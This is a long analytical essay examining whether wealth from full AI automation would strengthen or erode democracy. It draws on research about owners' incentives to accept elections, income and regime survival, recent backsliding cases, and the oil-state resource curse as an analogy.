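Even if rulers first granted rights because they needed people, those rights might survive after the need ends. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrialisation was holding down wages and concentrating capital, and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose, political power spread, and democratic governments built welfare states. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted that jobs like coal mining would give way to jobs like ultrasound technician. Goldstein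 and Salib expect markets and democratic institutions to adapt to AI in similarly unpredictable ways, though they say the institutions may need radical changes. For example, if AI systems could vote, someone could easily swamp an election by copying them.

The comparison with Marx is weaker than it looks. The miner's successor became an ultrasound technician because hospitals needed people to operate the machines, and they wouldn't need those people under full automation. Goldstein and Salib also say that one advantage of democracy is that it lets elites make believable promises to share wealth, which lowers the risk of revolution. Elites who no longer feared revolution would have less reason to make such promises.

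Institutions can outlast their power. Britain still has a king, but when he opens Parliament he reads a speech written by his ministers. Elections could survive in a similar way, held regularly but deciding very little.

Rights can also disappear outright. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them. This counts against the view that it is almost impossible to take the vote away from a group that has it. It also counts against the pessimists' theory, because Black Louisianans lost the vote through violence and law while landowners still needed their labour.

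Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions change slowly, but they argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that material incentives outweigh them in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, whatever their foraging ancestors had been like. Even if they are right, institutions might protect people for several generations.

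### Voters who do no paid work

Pensioners are hard for the pessimists to explain. Governments don't need them as workers or soldiers, and they can't go on strike, yet politicians are often afraid of them. An article in The Political Quarterly argues that electoral pressure from older voters, who want to protect the real value of their pensions, leads governments to concentrate on keeping inflation low and to invest too little in education and skills. People who produce nothing for the market can therefore get a lot from the state just by voting.

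The fact that governments keep spending on pensioners counts heavily against the idea that governments would stop spending on people as soon as those people stopped paying for themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether elections would survive. Pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. A government that took away pensioners' right to vote would have to worry that these workers would strike, and that soldiers and police officers with parents of their own would disobey orders. If nobody worked and machines did the policing, nobody could strike or disobey orders on behalf of people who lost the vote.

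### Acting before leverage disappears

Citizens still have leverage and could use it now to protect themselves. They could vote to tax AI companies, demand shares in them, or insist that people remain in charge of the police and the army.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the danger would be enough, because companies would lobby against measures to address it and governments would worry about falling behind other countries. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect human jobs and then find no workable way to do it. He thinks the best reason for hope is that AI could warn people about what was happening and advise them how to vote. But governments might not let the public have AI that was good at organising opposition to them.

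Timing could be a bigger problem. Duvenaud expects the early years of abundance to feel good, with better and cheaper services, so people might see little reason to fight while a strike could still work. They might also settle for a generous payment, which a later government could cut. To protect themselves, they would have to use their leverage to win something harder to take back.

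## The case that the outcome depends on institutions and ownership

Some researchers, mostly economists and political scientists, think AI-driven abundance could strengthen democracy in one country and weaken it in another. They think the effect depends on who gains and who loses from automation, and on whether governments repair the damage in time. Optimists and pessimists, by contrast, each expect abundance to push democracy in a single direction.

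### When losers accept elections

Democracy lasts only while the losers of elections accept the results. The political scientist Carles Boix argues in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) that people accept elections if they expect to do better under them than under a dictatorship, after accounting for what it would take to impose one. His account is largely about the rich, because a poorer majority can vote to tax them.

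Boix thinks the rich accept elections more easily when inequality is low, since the majority then has less to gain from taxing them. High average income also helps, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has plenty. The rich also have less to fear from elections if they can move their wealth abroad, where the winner can't reach it. And if keeping people from voting takes a large and expensive army, paying the tax may be cheaper.

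The claim that growth makes owners more tolerant of voters depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra income levels off. Suppose an elected government would take 30% of an owner's income and a dictator would take nothing. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. On that assumption, losing 30% hurts someone earning £10 million as much as someone earning £100,000. Growth therefore makes owners more tolerant only if satisfaction levels off faster than that, or if voters ask for a fixed sum rather than a fixed share. Abundance could make a fixed sum cheap, since a comfortable living for everyone would take a shrinking part of output. But voters who compared themselves with the owners might keep asking for more.

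### Who gains and who loses

Boix sets out what AI would do under partial automation, which he calls "quasi-automation", and under full automation.

| | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | Gain | Gain strongly |
| Highly educated workers | Gain | Lose |
| Other workers | Lose | Lose |
| Average income in rich countries | Rises | Rises |
| Average income in poorer countries | Unchanged or lower | Unchanged or lower |
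| Inequality | High | Extremely high if capital is expensive |
| How far assets are tied to one place | Less than now | Much less than now |

In rich countries, higher incomes and more mobile assets should make owners more willing to accept elections, while inequality should make them less willing. Engineers and lawyers might side with the owners while automation is partial, but they would lose too under full automation. The losers would then include many people who know how to run a campaign or bring a court case.

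Boix leaves open who would own the machines. If they stayed expensive, a few very rich people might own nearly all of them. If they became cheap, almost anyone might set up a small automated business, and the economy could resemble the networks of craftsmen in European towns before the Industrial Revolution.

Two rows of the table look less certain than they did in 2021. Boix relied on research that put office, transport and factory jobs at greatest risk and expected specialists to be fairly safe. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a preprint from May 2026, finds that AI may affect non-routine jobs in particular, and that forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable differ widely. Highly educated workers might therefore start losing out well before full automation. That would also make Boix's main remedy, training people for non-routine work, less effective.

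The row about assets is also doubtful. Data centres are much harder to move between countries than software. According to the preprint, AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets, which gives technology companies more reason to seek regulatory capture, meaning getting regulators to serve the companies they oversee. This fits Boix's theory but reverses his forecast, because owners who can't move their assets out of a country have more reason to control its government. Fixed assets are also easier to tax, so they could help voters as long as politicians stayed independent of the owners.

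### Elections as a way of repairing the damage

Boix thinks democracy is unlikely to collapse in rich countries, partly because no country that rich had lost its democracy by 2007, when his data end. His other reason is what he calls "re-equilibration". If automation hurts enough voters, politicians who want to keep their seats have to respond. They might pay for retraining, tax the winners, or pass laws that block some uses of the technology. If the policy works, tension falls and all sides keep accepting elections. Dictatorships mostly lack this mechanism, especially when automation doesn't hurt the ruling class.

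Boix attaches two conditions. The shock must not be too abrupt or too large, and rich people or industries must not have captured the politicians.

Recent history suggests that democracies may be slow to repair economic harm. In an August 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Daron Acemoglu said that the real wages of American men with no more than a high school education fell almost every year from 1980 to 2014. The country held nine presidential elections in that period. Boix describes a similar pattern across rich democracies in *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*. Trust in government fell from the 1980s, political elites did little, and many dissatisfied people stopped taking part in politics. In the 2000s, new politicians won their support by promising to undo globalisation.

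Even if elections took decades to produce a poor response to a slow shock, they might produce a faster response to a sudden one, because it may be harder to ignore. In March 2020 the US Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult within about two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over Covid-19. Mass unemployment among office workers might get a similarly quick response, although sending people money is much easier than changing who owns the machines.

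Politicians could also act before the harm arrives. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers 33 parliaments, argues that the politics of AI and work already extends beyond compensating people after they lose out. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that people shut out of a booming economy would be furious and might halt the boom. Halting it could count as a successful repair by Boix's definition and would preserve workers' leverage, but people would go without the cheap goods and medical advances that optimists hope for.

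The condition about money is less well met, at least in the United States. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of households gave 10–15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. Their donations once roughly equaled those of trade unions but were four times as large by 2012. The economist Paul Krugman thinks the progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy of mid-twentieth-century America would probably have contained the damage from AI. But he argues that AI is arriving when wealth in the country is more concentrated than it was in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century.

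Wealthy owners could use their money to weaken the government's response to inequality. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, argue that inequality increases elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent. This weakens democracy and makes it less able to reduce inequality, which then grows further. Suppose automation widens the gap between owners and workers by 10 points between elections. If a responsive government can reduce the gap by 12 points, it shrinks by 2. If lobbying cuts the government's reduction to 6 points, the gap grows by 4, and owners have more to spend on the next election.

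Bell and Korinek think a sudden loss of jobs could speed up this loop and leave a country stuck with much greater inequality and a public with little say. To limit inequality, they want governments to strengthen unions, enforce antitrust law and stop taxing employers more for hiring people than for buying machines. To protect democracy, they want governments to fund election campaigns and let citizens decide parts of public budgets.

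Boix cites research finding that inequality stops threatening a democracy's survival once a country is rich enough, but he shares their worry that politicians will become less accountable.

### Choosing what kind of AI to build

Boix mostly treats automation as an outside event that a country's politicians respond to. Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson think the technology itself is a political choice. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023) covers inventions from the plough to the computer. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, summarises the book as arguing that new technology raises wages only under certain conditions, including workers' power to bargain and strike, and machines that make workers more useful instead of replacing them.

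In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, published in August 2026, Acemoglu told Mounk that liberal democracy depends on shared prosperity because, unlike a dictatorship, it can't survive without people's support. After the Second World War, companies that wanted to make more cars and fridges had to hire more workers and pay them more. Digital automation broke that link by letting companies expand without hiring.

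Acemoglu wants companies to build what he calls pro-worker AI. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) defines this as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. One of Acemoglu's examples, described on the IWB Blog, is an AI system that uses sensors and records of past problems to help electricians find faults in complicated power grids. The same technology can have different effects depending on how employers use it. Acemoglu says Japanese and South Korean carmakers created many new tasks for workers when they brought in robots, and American carmakers didn't.

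In the interview *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, Cowen (2026) objected that automation has made people richer ever since the Industrial Revolution. He said the US labour share has fallen by only two percentage points, from 62% to 60%, once pay in company shares is included. Acemoglu replied that wages rose after the war largely because technology also created new kinds of work, which now make up 40–50% of what Americans do. He said automation alone can lower wages, as it did for many welders and painters in car factories.

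Cowen also asked how a government could enforce pro-worker AI. Acemoglu said he didn't want a regulator deciding which systems to allow. He hopes mainly to change what technology companies aspire to, with public policy in a supporting role. This approach seems weak against the incentives he describes, since a company that can cut its wage bill has good reason to do so whatever its founders aspire to.

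An AI system can make an electrician more valuable only while the job still needs an electrician. Full automation would remove that need, and the only choice left would be whether to build such machines at all. Acemoglu and Johnson wrote in 2023 that AI didn't seem to be advancing fast enough to cause mass joblessness. Acemoglu told Cowen that the models have since improved faster than he expected, though useful applications have spread slowly. He also told Mounk that he knows of no society that has sustained shared prosperity without growth in wages and jobs. If he is right, his view of full automation should be close to the pessimists'.

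### Countries without an AI industry

Boix is much gloomier about poorer countries. Many countries grew richer by using cheap labour to make clothes and other simple goods, then moving on to more complicated products. If robots did the work, companies would have no reason to put factories where wages were low, and could save on transport by building them near their customers. Middle-income countries might lose industries they already have. The poorest might never industrialise, and would keep relying on raw materials and tourism. Boix expects this to make their democracies more fragile and their dictatorships less likely to democratise.

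Elections would also be a poor way to fix the problem there. Clothing brings in about four-fifths of Bangladesh's export earnings. If robots in Ohio could sew shirts more cheaply, Americans could vote for a share of the profits, but no government Bangladeshis elected could tax the factory or the company that supplied its robots. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that rich countries have rarely made large, lasting transfers to poor ones.

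The owners of AI might have leverage over whole countries. Carvalho describes a possible future in which a few companies in the United States and China, working closely with their governments, control much of the world economy. They could cut off a country's access to AI, which would have the effect of a national strike. A government that depended on these companies might worry more about them than about its voters.

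Emigration might not help much either. Boix suggests that rich countries gradually open their borders, since moving may become the main way for people in poor countries to escape poverty. The Argument expects the opposite, because the best case for immigration has been that the economy needs workers. If it no longer did, voters would see new arrivals as extra people to support.

Poor countries could fare better if the machines became cheap. Boix notes that these countries might then expand manufacturing for their own people, much as mobile phones spread in places with few landlines. The Argument adds that AI could lower the cost of good schools, health care and government. Both possibilities depend on whether poor countries can buy or copy the technology on reasonable terms.

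### Whether good institutions need leverage behind them

Pessimists can reply that strong institutions are a product of workers' leverage and would weaken along with it. Boix's history supports them: he writes that twentieth-century businesses supported public health and education because they needed healthy, well-trained workers. Carvalho describes what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome, in which elites who no longer depend on workers would undo the reforms of the twentieth century and see no reason to support a basic income.

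Acemoglu answers that societies can reform before a disaster forces them to. In the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century, Americans introduced a federal income tax, the direct election of senators, and new antitrust laws. But employers needed workers then, so this example mainly supports making reforms while employers still need workers.

Boix's theory offers a better answer because it doesn't require owners to need workers. In his theory, owners accept elections when the taxes that follow would cost them less than repression. Abundance could lower both costs, and Boix himself mentions the possibility of a fully robotic police force, which would make repression cheaper. If the cost of repression fell faster than the cost of sharing, owners might stop accepting elections even though they could easily afford the taxes.

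Owners would also have to consider what a dictator might do to them. In 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and later broke up his oil company. Owners who fear similar treatment may want independent courts and limits on the ruler. But they could have both without letting everyone vote. English judges gained secure tenure in 1701, when only a small minority of men could vote.

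## Does national wealth protect democracy?

The best evidence for the optimists is that rich countries are usually democracies and poor countries usually aren't. *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix, 2011) reports that 94% of countries with incomes above $10,000 per person had free and competitive elections in 1999, compared with only 18% of those below $2,000. According to *Economic Development and Democracy* (Treisman, 2020), the only countries that have ever passed about $25,000 in income per person are democracies, dictatorships with huge oil revenues, and Singapore.

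Wealth and democracy might go together for several reasons. Wealth might turn dictatorships into democracies, as many readers of Lipset believed. It might not create democracies but help them survive once they exist. Democracy might make countries rich. Or an earlier cause, such as colonial history, might have made some countries both rich and democratic. Only the first two explanations would give us much reason to expect wealth from AI to help democracy.

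### Creating democracies or keeping them alive

In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) tried to separate the first two explanations. They followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990, leaving out six that got at least half their income from oil. They classified every government as a democracy or a dictatorship, then calculated how often each kind ended per year at each income level. Their income figures are in 1985 dollars, and US prices have roughly tripled since then.

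| Income per person | Democracies that fell each year | Dictatorships that fell each year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Over $7,000 | 0% | 3.3% |

At the rate in the top row, a democracy would last eight years on average. No democracy fell at an income above $6,055, the level of Argentina in 1975, although 32 democracies spent a total of 736 years above it. Boix found the same pattern over a longer period. He counted 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, including Germany in 1933 and Chile in 1973. Half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, and a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened above $10,000 in 1996 dollars, or roughly $20,000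 today.

Przeworski and Limongi concluded that wealth preserves democracies but doesn't create them. Dictatorships fall for many reasons, such as a lost war or the death of a founder, and the new democracy will probably last if the country is rich and collapse if it is poor. Above a per capita income of $5,000, dictatorships fell at a rate of 5.7% a year and democarcies at 0.2%. If those rates continued, about 96% of countries that rich would eventually be democracies, even if wealth played no part in ending dictatorships.

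Taiwan grew rich under a dictatorship and then became a democracy, but wealth may not have caused the change. A dictatorship with a constant 2% chance of falling each year has about a 50% chance of falling within 34 years, even if the country stays poor.

Their figures are much stronger evidence that wealth helps democracies survive than that it doesn't help create them. Dictatorships with per capita incomes of $5,001–6,000 fell nearly ten times as often as those below $1,000. Przeworski and Limongi stress that the rate dropped again among the richest dictatorships, but they had only 30 annual observations above $7,000, with one transition. In 2003, Boix and Stokes challenged them using data going back to the nineteenth century, and found that development predicted both the creation and the survival of democracies.

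Even the claim about survival is less certain over the long run than it looks. If a rich democracy had a 0.4% chance of falling each year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no breakdowns in 736 years. At that rate, a democracy would have about a one in three chance of falling within a century.

The same data are somewhat reassuring about what would happen if an AI boom ended. The annual rate at which democracies fell was 5.2% after their economies failed to grow and 1.6% after they grew. But those above $7,000 went through a combined 107 years without growth, and none fell. A stagnant rich country could still become less tolerant, as Friedman argues, without becoming a dictatorship.

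### The same country over time

The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but this doesn't show that Colombia would become more democratic if it became richer. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Income and Democracy*, therefore compared each country with its own past. Their basic equation, in words, is:

*democracy score = α × previous score + γ × previous income + country effect + period effect + chance*

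The country effect, a fixed number for each country, absorbs everything about the country that doesn't change, such as its colonial history. The period effect absorbs worldwide changes, such as the end of the Cold War. With both accounted for, γ is the effect of income, which enters the equation as a logarithm.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that the link between income and democracy between 1960 and 2000 disappeared once they controlled for fixed differences between countries. It also disappeared in a smaller set of countries covering the whole twentieth century. As a simplified illustration, suppose one country's income doubles from $5,000 to $10,000 while its democracy score stays at 0.3, and another's doubles from $20,000 to $40,000 while its score stays at 0.9. Neither became more democratic as it grew richer, even though comparing the two would suggest that income brings democracy.

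They also looked for changes in income that had nothing to do with a country's politics, such as the extra income it gets when its trading partners boom. This extra income had no detectable effect on democracy either, and neither did income they predicted from past savings rates.

Over the past 500 years, countries that grew richer also became more democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues think this happened because countries took different paths at a few turning points, such as colonisation, and some paths led to both wealth and democracy. The link weakened a lot when they accounted for religion, the date of independence and early limits on rulers. In follow-up work they found that income didn't help democracies survive either, which contradicts Przeworski and Limongi's view that it does.

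One weakness of this method is that a country with the top democracy score can't score any higher. If Denmark doubled its income and stayed fully democratic, this would count in the equation as evidence that income doesn't matter, even if wealth had kept Denmark democratic. Many of the richest countries already had the top score by 1960.

Boix's 2011 study addresses part of the problem by starting in 1820, when there were hardly any democracies. He used the same kind of country and period effects and found that doubling a country's income eventually raised its democracy score by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. He thinks Acemoglu and colleagues missed the effect because their long-run data covered only about 25 countries, although there were more than 50 sovereign states in 1900. The effect was weaker after 1945, which Boix attributes partly to the superpowers' support for friendly dictators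 during the Cold War. It also faded in countries already rich and democratic.

Boix also disputes the idea that old institutions caused both wealth and democracy. Differences in income explained only about 1% of the differences in democracy between countries in 1850, but 47% by 1930. If the same institutions had directly produced both, the richer countries of 1850 should already have been more democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that those institutions produced growth first and democracy later, and national statistics probably couldn't rule that out.

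Treisman found that a dictatorship's wealth predicts democratization much better over decades than over a single year. Using data since 1820, he compared dictatorships with incomes of $10,000 and $1,000. The richer dictatorship was only 1.5 percentage points more likely to introduce at least minimally competitive elections within one year, but 69 points more likely within twenty. He thinks development makes a country ready for democracy, but the change usually comes only when a dictator dies or loses power. Spain, for example, was rich enough that democracy was likely well before Francisco Franco died in 1975.

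Fast growth, unlike high income, can help dictators stay in power, because it makes people more content and gives the government more money. Income per person in Indonesia tripled under Suharto, who still looked secure in 1996. Two years later, protests during an economic crisis forced him out. An AI boom might therefore strengthen dictators at first, even if it weakened them eventually. If AI also cured most diseases, as Amodei hopes, dictators might live and rule much longer.

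Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that wealth helps democracies survive, and weaker evidence that it helps create them over a decade or two.

### Why the rich might stop resisting elections

Przeworski and Limongi, like Boix, think losing an election hurts rich people less as they grow richer. Suppose a rich person's satisfaction is 100 − (2,100 ÷ their income in thousands of pounds), and an elected government would take 30% of that income.

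| Owner's income | Satisfaction without the tax | Satisfaction after the tax | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 79 | 70 | 9 |
| £1 million | 97.9 | 97 | 0.9 |

Suppose also that the owner loses 3 points by supporting a dictatorship, because they might go to prison or be killed if it failed. At £100,000, the owner would rather take that risk than lose 9 points to the tax. At £1 million, the owner would rather pay the tax, even though it is ten times as large.

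In this example, satisfaction levels off faster than the logarithm of income, as Boix's argument requires, and repression lowers an owner's satisfaction by a fixed 3 points. If owners could pay other people to take the risks, repression would also hurt them less as they grew richer. If robot police reduced the loss to 0.5 points, even the owner with £1 million would prefer a dictatorship.

Przeworski and Limongi add that rich countries take longer to rebuild what a struggle for power destroys, which makes the struggle less attractive. Machines that could rebuild factories quickly would weaken this deterrent too.

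Treisman doubts that the mechanism explains much. He asks why poor voters would stop at a modest tax if they could take the rich's property. In most historical cases, democracy didn't come about because a wealthy elite agreed to it. Revolutions and generals often removed the old rulers, and some of the rulers who did share power were left-wing juntas. He also notes that democracies often haven't taxed the rich much more heavily, and dictatorships have seized and redistributed land more often than democracies have.

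The mechanism does fit research by Pablo Beramendi, Carles Boix and Daniel Stegmueller, who studied every sovereign country since 1900 and found that a high level of development cancels the harm inequality does to democratic stability. If this held for AI-driven abundance, democracy might survive even if a few people owned most of the machines.

But no rich country on record has had the inequality that full automation might bring. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023) compares countries using the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. Between 1900 and 2017, poor countries ranged from about 25 to over 80, but rich countries only from about 20 to 45. If workers received 3% of national income and few of them owned anything, the index would be far above 45. Evidence from past rich countries therefore tells us little about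 whether a democracy could survive that level of inequality.

### Backsliding and breakdown in rich countries

In 2023 Boix wrote that there was little evidence of democratic reversals in developed countries. Since then, democracy has declined sharply in the United States, which is several times richer than Boix's $10,000 line. The country's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues report that it dropped from 20th to 51st in the world in a single year. Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years.

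This is backsliding, not breakdown, although V-Dem reassesses elections only in election years, so its 2025 scores for them rest on the 2024 election.

Nord and colleagues also list Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom as countries where democracy is declining, but they still classify every country in Western Europe and North America as a democracy. In South Korea, another rich democracy, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, and parliament voted it down within hours. These cases fit the view that wealth protects democracies from collapse much better than it protects their quality.

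Treisman's results are consistent with this. He found no sign that higher income helped countries remain liberal democracies, the category with the strictest standards, over one, five or ten years. In his estimates, higher income was associated with a slightly lower chance of keeping that status. Income did seem to help over twenty years, but he had only 57 observations for that period.

The tax mechanism might explain this difference. It gives owners a reason not to fund a coup, but no reason to defend newspapers or judges. If a tax rise hardly affects them, they may not mind a president ignoring Congress either, at least until the president targets them.

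Backsliding can still end in breakdown. Nord and colleagues identify 28 countries that were democracies when their current decline began, and they now classify 15 of them as autocracies. One is Hungary, so by V-Dem's standards democracy has already broken down in a country whose income per person is well above Boix's line.

But on 12 April 2026, Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán after 16 years in power. With nearly all votes counted, Péter Magyar's Tisza party had 53% of the vote to 38% for Orbán's alliance, and 138 of the 199 seats, according to OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026). An electoral system that rewards the largest party gave Tisza the two-thirds majority it needed to change the constitution. Orbán conceded quickly, surprising observers who had feared he would contest the result, Axios reported in *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). Hungary probably remained a democracy throughout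 Orbán's rule, if a democracy is a country whose government can lose an election and leaves office when it does.

Turkey is a harder case for the view that wealth is enough to protect democracy. Nord and colleagues describe it as a stable autocracy, and its income was around or above Boix's line when its democracy failed. In March 2025 the authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's strongest rival. The opposition still wins some elections, especially local ones, so some researchers might call this severe backsliding rather than autocracy. Either way, it would be unwise to treat $10,000, or any other income, as a line beyond which democracy is safe.

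### Wealth that people worked for

Nearly all the rich democracies in these studies became rich by employing most of their people, so wages and schooling rose with national income. The average annual wage in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to over $1,600 by 1924, according to Boix's 2023 paper. In Britain, industrialists lobbied for public schools as they needed more skilled workers, and the share of ten-year-olds enrolled rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, according to Treisman.

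Treisman thinks income is mostly a sign of these other changes and probably not the main cause of democracy. Przeworski and Limongi found that income still predicted whether democracies survived after they accounted for education, so education can't be the whole explanation. But they couldn't test whether wealth protects a democracy that no longer needs workers, because every rich democracy they studied needed workers.

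Whether AI wealth would also protect democracy depends on why wealth has protected it so far. If democracies survived because taxes hurt rich owners less, the protection might continue, as long as repression stayed difficult. Boix also thinks that ending mass poverty removed one of the main causes of riots, revolutions and coups. Public payments could keep people out of poverty even if they had no jobs. If the protection came from the need for workers, it would weaken as machines replaced them.

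Przeworski and Limongi left out the oil states, which became rich without employing many of their own people. Those states offer a better test than more data on rich industrial countries, which won't settle the question.

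## Does oil income make countries less democratic?

The political resource curse is the claim that income from oil or minerals makes a country less democratic or keeps it autocratic. Researchers have found much more evidence that oil prolongs dictatorships than that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

### How oil could free rulers from their citizens

The theory began with scholars of the Middle East. In a 1970 essay on Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a state that receives large rents from foreign companies, governments or individuals. Most of the essay was about industrial development, according to *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021). But Mahdavy ended by observing that a government with enough oil money could grow without taxing its citizens, which left it freer to bribe pressure groups and suppress dissidents.

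Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). Beblawi added that the rents must go directly to the government and that only a few people can be involved in producing them, as would also be true of AI income under full automation. Coffee exports don't meet this definition, because growing coffee takes many workers and most of the money goes to farmers and traders first. Luciani distinguished states that have to tax what their citizens produce from states that mainly hand out money. Other writers summed up the theory by reversing the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation."

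The political scientist Michael Ross made these ideas testable. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) described three ways oil might keep a country autocratic.

The first is that oil money lets a government keep taxes low and spending high, so citizens have less reason to demand a say. The government can also use the money to stop independent groups from forming, or to make them dependent on the state. Ross cites research showing that rulers in Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, which relied partly on foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad, demands for representation grew when both fell in the 1980s. But the Middle East scholar John Waterbury found little evidence that taxes had ever led people in the region to demand democracy, though heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside.

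The second is repression. Citizens of an oil state may want democracy as much as anyone else, but their government can afford more soldiers and police. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. Such spending doesn't always work. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil income on the military, but a revolution overthrew him in 1979.

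The third is that oil can make a country rich without modernising its society. The money can come without the schooling and skilled jobs that, in the optimists' account, help create demand for democracy. Ronald Inglehart, whose work on values supports the optimistic case, accepted this, writing that if wealth alone produced democracy, "Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies."

These mechanisms can operate together, but they describe very different societies. In the first, people are fairly content with their rulers; in the second, they are afraid of them; and in the third, they never come to want democracy much. Only the second, repression, requires forces that will obey the ruler.

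### The first large test

Ten of the fifteen countries most reliant on oil in the mid-1990s were in the Middle East and North Africa, so any link between oil and dictatorship might have come from something else about that region. Ross therefore used data on 113 countries around the world from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil by comparing fuel exports with national income. He also accounted for income per person, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's democracy score five years earlier.

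Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic. In Ross's main estimate, extra fuel exports worth 10% of national income were associated with a democracy score about 0.35 points lower on a 0-to-10 scale five years later. Other minerals had a similar effect. Ross also found some support for each of the three mechanisms.

One weakness was that he measured oil exports as a share of national income. Suppose two countries each export $5 billion of oil, but one has a national income of $10 billion and the other $100 billion. Oil exports equal 50% of the first country's income and 5% of the second's. Poor countries therefore tend to look more reliant on oil, and they are also less likely to be democracies for other reasons. Many later studies used oil income per person instead.

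Reverse causation is another problem, because dictatorship might make a country reliant on oil. A manufacturer can avoid a country where the ruler might seize its factory, but an oil company has to drill where the oil is. If a dictator scared away every business except the oil companies, oil would make up a larger share of the economy, even if oil income hadn't helped keep the dictator in power.

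The political scientist Kristopher Ramsay tried to get around this in 2011 by using natural disasters. A disaster can raise the price of oil and so increase the income of producers elsewhere, whatever their politics. Ramsay studied 48 oil producers from 1968 to 2002 and found that this extra income made them less democratic. Critics replied that the biggest exporters often respond to a price rise by pumping more oil, so his result might partly reflect what is peculiar about big exporters.

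### Comparing a country with its own past

Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, including its religion, its history and its royal family's power. Researchers can account for some of these differences, but they can't measure them all. They usually address this by comparing each country with its own past, using a method called fixed effects, as Acemoglu and colleagues did for income. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used this method.

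Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used the same approach in a much larger challenge, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They collected data going back to 1800 and first compared resource income with democracy scores in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher in eight countries, the two tended to rise together in 19, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They then applied fixed effects to 163 countries and found that higher oil income went with slightly more democracy, if anything. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

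Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the comparison of 53 countries lacked a control group. The oil states among them became somewhat more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more democratic over the same period. If oil slowed a change that was happening almost everywhere, an oil state could become more democratic and still be less democratic than it would have been without oil.

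Fixed effects can miss oil's effect on democracy because, according to the theory, oil stops countries from changing. A dictatorship with the lowest possible democracy score can't score any lower when it finds more oil, just as Denmark couldn't score any higher when it became richer. If a ruler uses oil money to prevent any change, the unchanged score can then look like evidence that oil has no effect.

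The problem is worse when researchers simply classify countries as democracies or dictatorships. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) uses data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, of which 58 were always dictatorships and 25 were always democracies. Fixed effects would have removed all 83 from the analysis because they never switched, and these included many of the dictatorships that the theory is meant to explain. Wiens and colleagues used a different method that kept them in, but they had to assume that unmeasured differences between countries were unrelated to how much oil each country had.

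### After governments took control of the oil

Andersen and Ross also argued that most of the past two centuries provides very little evidence about how oil affects democracy. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 prices, until Mexico did in 1918. Only four countries produced that much in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

Even where there was plenty of oil, governments didn't get most of the money at first. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies known as the Seven Sisters, including the forerunners of Exxon and BP, controlled most of the oil industry outside the West. They owned the local producers, the shipping and the marketing, and kept most of the rents. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept much worse contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by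 1974.

Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without it became democracies more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the ratio was about five to one. They then added a break around 1980 to Haber and Menaldo's own fixed-effects model and found that higher oil income was associated with less democracy after the break.

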